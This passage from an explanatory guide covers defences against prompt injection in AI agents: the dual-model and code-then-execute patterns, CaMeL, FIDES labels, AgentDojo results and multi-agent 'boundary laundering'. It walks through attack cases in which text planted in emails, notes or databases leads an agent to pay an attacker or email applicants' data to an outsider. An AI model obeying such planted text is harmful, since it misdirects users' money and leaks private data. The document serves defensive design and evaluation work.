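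**Map-reduce** gives each document to a separate model with no tools, which must answer in a narrow format. Ordinary code or another model then combines the answers. If the bookkeeper wants all of this month's invoices sent to the accountant, one model per file answers only whether the file is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file included, as they already could with a fake invoice, but that file can't affect how the agent treats the other files.

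*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) introduces the **dual model** pattern. A privileged model has the tools and reads only trusted input, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, carries data between them. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the controller stores the summary under a name such as `$VAR2`. The privileged model can have the controller display `$VAR2` but never sees its contents. It can see the quarantined model's output only when the controller can verify that output, such as a category from a fixed list.

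Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if even one programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. An attacker could also manipulate a summary to trick the user into pasting private data into the attacker's website.

With **code-then-execute**, the model writes a complete program, which can contain conditions, loops and calls to quarantined models. The program then runs on the untrusted data.

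**Context minimization** removes text from the model's input once it is no longer needed, and is mainly a defence against hostile users. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds instructions to offer a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database query, the system deletes the request, and the model writes its reply from the query's results. The customer can still influence the query. For example, a user of a chatbot that answers from medicine leaflets could get the model to skip a warning when it selects passages.

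| Pattern | What does it prevent? | What does the developer give up? | Which tasks suit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Tool results influencing the model | Any answer that requires reading the results | A support menu with a few fixed actions |
| Plan-then-execute | Untrusted text adding a tool to the plan | Changing the plan after seeing the data | Sending today's schedule to a known colleague |
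| Map-reduce | One document affecting the treatment of another | Free-text comparison of documents | Sorting invoices, product reviews or job applications |
| Dual model | Untrusted text reaching the model that has the tools | Simplicity, and choices based on free text | Summarising email, comparing hotels |
| Code-then-execute | Untrusted text adding steps to the program | Tasks that the model can't program in advance | Office tasks with several linked steps |
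| Context minimization | The user's wording shaping the final reply | Replies that respond to the user's details | Public chatbots that answer from trusted documents |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable security guarantees. They recommend building agents for one application and combining patterns. They support this with ten case studies, from a shell assistant to a medical chatbot, but these are worked designs rather than tests.

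### CaMeL, step by step

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, the best-known example of code-then-execute. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the flaw in the dual model pattern that led to CaMeL. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. When the quarantined model looks for the address, text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker, even though it never read the planted text.

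CaMeL would handle the bookkeeper's request in four steps.

1. **Writing the program.** The privileged model sees the request and the tool descriptions, but not the email. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, simplified here:

```python
email = read_latest_email(sender="Northlight")
invoice = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the amount and the account number",
    email, output_schema=Invoice)
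pay(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

2. **Extracting the data.** The quarantined model reads the email and returns an amount and an account number. If it obeys the instruction about the customer list, nothing happens, because it has no tools and the program has no step for sending email.

3. **Labelling the values.** CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, attaches tags to every value. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. `invoice` was derived from `email`, so the account number has an untrusted source. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they are not the unforgeable tickets that Saltzer and Schroeder described.

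4. **Checking each call.** Before a tool runs, the interpreter applies a policy to the labelled arguments. The shop's policy might always allow the agent to read email, but allow payments only to accounts from a trusted source. This account number fails the check, so CaMeL refuses the payment or asks the bookkeeper.

A better program would avoid the question by taking the account number from the shop's own records:

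```python
supplier = look_up_supplier("Northlight")
pay(account=supplier.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

The attacker's account number now has no effect, though the amount still comes from the email.

A program can also contain conditions. For example, it might pay small invoices at once and hold large ones for a manager. An attacker who controls the amount can choose which branch runs but can't add a new one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls this branch steering. Developers should ask whether each branch would be acceptable if an attacker had chosen it.

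Splitting the work between two models also improves privacy. The privileged model's provider never sees the email, and the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer.

### Labels in FIDES

CaMeL fixes the program in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system from Microsoft researchers that keeps the ordinary loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time. In FIDES, how freely the model can act depends on labels that ordinary code maintains.

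FIDES gives every value an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of the people who may read the value. When FIDES combines values, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. It is untrusted if any input was untrusted, and only people who could read every input may read it. For example, if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

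The conversation also has a label. If the model read Northlight's email directly, the conversation would become untrusted, and so would every tool call the model proposed from then on. FIDES therefore replaces a value with a variable name whenever showing the value to the model would make the conversation's label stricter. The model can pass the variable to a tool, have a quarantined model extract something from it, or inspect it and accept the stricter label.

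The table follows the invoice through FIDES. As in the researchers' tests, FIDES here hides values only because of their integrity labels.

| Step | Value | Integrity | Who may read it? | What does the planning model see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper makes the request | The request | Trusted | Anyone, by default | The text |
| The agent reads the email | The body of the email | Untrusted | The shop and Northlight | A variable name |
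| A quarantined model extracts the amount | The amount | Untrusted | The shop and Northlight | A variable name |
| The agent looks up the supplier | Northlight's account number | Trusted | The shop and Northlight | The number |
| The model proposes a payment | The choice of tool, and the account | Trusted | The shop and Northlight | Its own call |
| | The amount in the call | Untrusted | The shop and Northlight | A variable name |

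FIDES now applies the shop's policy. One possible rule requires the choice of tool and the account to be trusted but accepts an untrusted amount, so the payment goes through to the real Northlight. A stricter rule requires every argument to be trusted, so it blocks this payment unless the shop takes the amount from its own purchase order. Both rules block a payment to the account number in the email.

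The list of readers matters if the agent then tries to send Northlight a confirmation. If the model has also read the shop's budget, which only the shop may read, the shop becomes the conversation's only permitted reader. A confidentiality rule on the email tool then blocks the message.

Sometimes the model has to learn something about the email, such as whether it contains an invoice, before it can choose the next step. FIDES can have the quarantined model answer yes or no and then reveal only that answer. The label also records the answer's type, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted source while rejecting free text. A yes or no is too short to contain planted instructions, but it can still do harm if the developer bases an action on the answer to a question like "has the manager approved this?", because whoever wrote the email controls that answer. The researchers left this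 feature out of their tests because most of the tasks didn't need it.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most of the evidence on these designs comes from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (2024), which introduced 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases. Later versions have more than 900 test cases. The agent works in a simulated office, bank, travel service or Slack workspace. Each test case pairs an ordinary task, such as summarising unread email, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the attacker's text is planted where outsiders' text would normally appear, for instance in the body of an email. After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts and mailboxes to see whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attack did.

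*AgentDyn* (2026) summarises CaMeL's result on AgentDojo as near-zero attack success while utility remained high. Debenedetti was also the first author of the AgentDojo paper, so CaMeL's designers knew the benchmark well. Costa and colleagues give more detail for FIDES, which they tested mainly with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed without an attack and, from separate runs, the number of attacks the researchers judged to have really succeeded.

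| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES without label checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

Label checks cut the ordinary agent's average completion rate across the four settings from 84 to 42 percent. FIDES averaged 50 percent under the same checks, so selectively hiding values recovered about a fifth of the loss. FIDES recovered more with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1. Its completion rate was then 16 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent's when both had checks, and only 6.3 points lower when neither did. FIDES also needs extra model calls to query hidden values, which take time and tokens, and the researchers had not optimised it for speed.

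The 21 attacks on FIDES without checks succeeded because the model could inspect hidden text and then continue with the task. A simpler planner that never revealed hidden text allowed no real attacks even without checks, but it completed only about 47 percent of tasks.

The zeros are less impressive than they look, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but a developer labeling real data doesn't know in advance where an attacker will write.

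AgentDojo's code counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, but the researchers rejected all three after inspecting them. Across all the planners, they excluded cases in which a policy had blocked the tool, only the wording of some text had changed, or their policy permitted the action, such as sending a Slack message without a link. A company that doesn't want its agent to post an attacker's messages to Slack might count those messages as successful attacks.

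### What the designs guarantee

Attack rates depend on the model and on the attacks that researchers tried. The guarantees don't, but they are narrower than "no prompt injection".

CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity. As Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term, an agent has this property if its run stays within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Planted text can affect which branch of that plan the agent takes, but it can't add a tool call. CaMeL's policies provide a separate guarantee about data flow, whose strength depends on how good the policies are.

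FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy for confidential data, which means the data can't flow directly to a place where the attacker may see it. Indirect leaks remain possible. For example, if the agent pays an invoice immediately only when the shop's bank balance is above 10,000 dollars, Northlight can learn something about the balance from the payment date. Preventing such leaks would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything private, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive.

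All these guarantees rest on conditions that the developer has to meet:

- The request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. A poisoned description from another company's server can shape the plan itself.
- The labels are correct, and the policy forbids the harmful action.
- Every tool call passes through the check. A forged call can avoid all of this unless the dispatcher verifies where calls come from.
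- The interpreter has no gaps.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports holes in CaMeL's defences and presents an agent that runs on a formally verified interpreter. The agent has so far been tested only on AgentDojo's banking tasks, some of which required relaxing the defences. The paper's language requires developers to write down each relaxation. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects to CaMeL's use of Python because features such as exceptions and dynamic types make programs hard to analyse before they run. It recommends a small language designed for security. *CaMeLoT* keeps CaMeL's run-time checks and adds a way to verify the plan beforehand.

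### Tasks whose next step depends on the text

Suppose Northlight's email tells customers to download the invoice from a new website instead of including it. CaMeL's program has no step for this, because the model wrote it before anyone opened the email. The model can write branches for cases it foresees, but it can't foresee everything a supplier might do.

Researchers disagree about how many tasks require an agent to choose its actions based on untrusted data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that an email assistant's choice of actions should very rarely depend on what untrusted messages say. *AgentDyn* argues that real tasks increasingly require agents to replan as they go, and that AgentDojo hides this because only six of its 97 tasks require replanning. Costa and colleagues used a broader category, tasks in which the right tool calls or the answer depend on what the agent reads. Their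 percentages work out to about 20 of the 97 tasks, mostly in banking and Slack. A fixed program suits the shop's bookkeeper, because paying an invoice takes much the same steps every time, but it is far less suitable for a personal assistant told to "deal with my inbox".

AgentDyn has 60 tasks of its own, involving GitHub, shopping and daily life. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed none of them with any model tested in AgentDyn, and that no attack succeeded. The lack of successful attacks is weak evidence of security, since an agent that completes no tasks is also hard to exploit. The failure to complete tasks may be partly due to missing configuration. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own tests on AgentDyn because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each setting. The result is better evidence that CaMeL takes a lot of work to adapt than that it could never do such tasks.

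A planner can write many more branches in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a whole computer and have to plan for whatever may appear on the screen. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About 40 percent of the branching conditions depended on what the agent observed, so a hostile web page could steer the agent at many more points than a hostile email can in the invoice program.

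### False data in a permitted action

Suppose Northlight's real invoice was for 90 dollars, and the attacker changed it to 900. The bookkeeper asked for the payment, the program includes it, and the money goes to Northlight's true account. If the policy accepts an untrusted amount, the shop overpays by 810 dollars even though control-flow integrity holds. The label records only that an outsider supplied the amount, so the shop has to compare the invoice with its purchase order to find out that the amount is false.

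The same applies to text. Costa and colleagues point out that one email in a batch could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent would then send to the right person as planned.

Labels help with the false damage report about C-17's lamp, which rules about single calls could not catch. The claim that the lamp arrived broken would have an untrusted label, and a policy could refuse any refund that depends on it. But an honest customer's complaint has the same label, so the policy would also refuse the legitimate refunds the agent is meant to pay. The shop would need either evidence from a source it trusts, such as its warehouse's inspection of the returned lamp, or a person to decide.

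### Labels that block useful work

FIDES reduced completion rates most on banking tasks, from 98.8 percent for the unprotected agent to 52.5 percent with checks. Many of these tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for instance to schedule a payment. Reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment, as intended, because the file could contain anyone's instructions.

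Other failures were mistakes by the model. In one Slack task, it listed all the channels although the user had already named the right one, and this unnecessary list made the conversation untrusted. It also mixed up variable names. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, but an untrusted file will remain untrusted whichever model is used.

Developers can label more data as trusted. A shop could trust the sender's address on an email if the mail servers have authenticated it. It could also trust a document that a prompt injection detector has cleared, but the guarantee would then be no stronger than the detector. Asking a person to review every blocked call brings back approval fatigue.

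Labels can also be too loose. In one banking task, the agent is supposed to change the account password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The agent judged the transactions by their amounts, without reading the untrusted descriptions, and changed the password. The policy allowed this because amounts were labeled as trusted, even though the sender of a payment chooses the amount.

### CaMeL across several agents

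Peters-Gill and colleagues showed in October 2026 that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a group of them. They connected three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2. An orchestrator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, had it summarised, and asked a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the database survived in the summary, which the orchestrator included in its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so its privileged model wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

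The researchers call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent treats as untrusted reaches the next as a trusted instruction. They also proved that if a system has at least two agents that can pass results on freely, and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data influence an agent's plan.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts. One is the instruction, which the interpreter prevents from depending on any tool's output. The other contains everything that came from a tool, as variables with their labels, and the receiving agent's privileged model has no access to the contents. In the shop, the browsing agent's claim about order A-2077 would reach the billing agent as a variable, not as part of its instructions.

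In a test, they divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. The table shows the percentage that succeeded.

| | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

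The few attacks that got past separate CaMeL agents all relied on boundary laundering. They were rare because AgentDojo's attacks were not designed to exploit this weakness, but the job applicant test shows that a deliberate attempt can work. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack on its own, so this benchmark can no longer measure what CaMeL adds to such a model. The researchers warn that this result does not mean the model is immune, since attacks that adapt to their target have succeeded against every leading model in large tests. For the strongest models, CaMeL's guarantee is now a better reason to use it than these measurements are.

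On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for several agents, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. The developers also had to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the privileged model writes code to process that output without access to it. None of these tests used data-flow policies, which would block more harmful calls and probably more useful ones.

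### Adoption in shipping frameworks

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework in May 2026 as an experimental feature. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), it is part of the core Python package from version 1.3.0. A .NET version was still to come when Microsoft wrote the documentation. The developer labels the data that tools return and marks sensitive tools as closed to untrusted conversations. The shop could mark its payment tool this way with one setting. By default, the framework hides untrusted results behind variables and blocks calls that break a policy, but a developer can have it ask a person instead of blocking the call.

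Microsoft's announcement says that the framework treats the output of an unlabeled tool as trusted and public, but its documentation gives the default as untrusted and public. Depending on which default applies, a missing label could block a payment or let an attacker's text pass as trusted, so developers should set the default themselves. Microsoft also acknowledges that the labels can be too restrictive, because once untrusted text enters a conversation, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer removes that text.

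Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes two further experiments, both with GitHub. GitHub's MCP server can attach labels to its results, and Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, can enforce policies on some of that server's tools. Both features are off by default. The server labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private repositories as private and trusted. The "trusted" label is an approximation, because an employee may have copied an outsider's bug report into a private repository.

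Most MCP servers supply no labels, so Microsoft suggests that clients could infer policies from tool annotations. For example, a client could always allow a tool marked as read-only and limited to a closed set of data. Relying on annotations is safe only with servers the developer already trusts.

To find out how many legitimate calls enforcement would block, developers can turn it off and leave labelling on. The framework then records the calls it would have blocked, and the shop could count how many of them involved genuine invoices from its suppliers.
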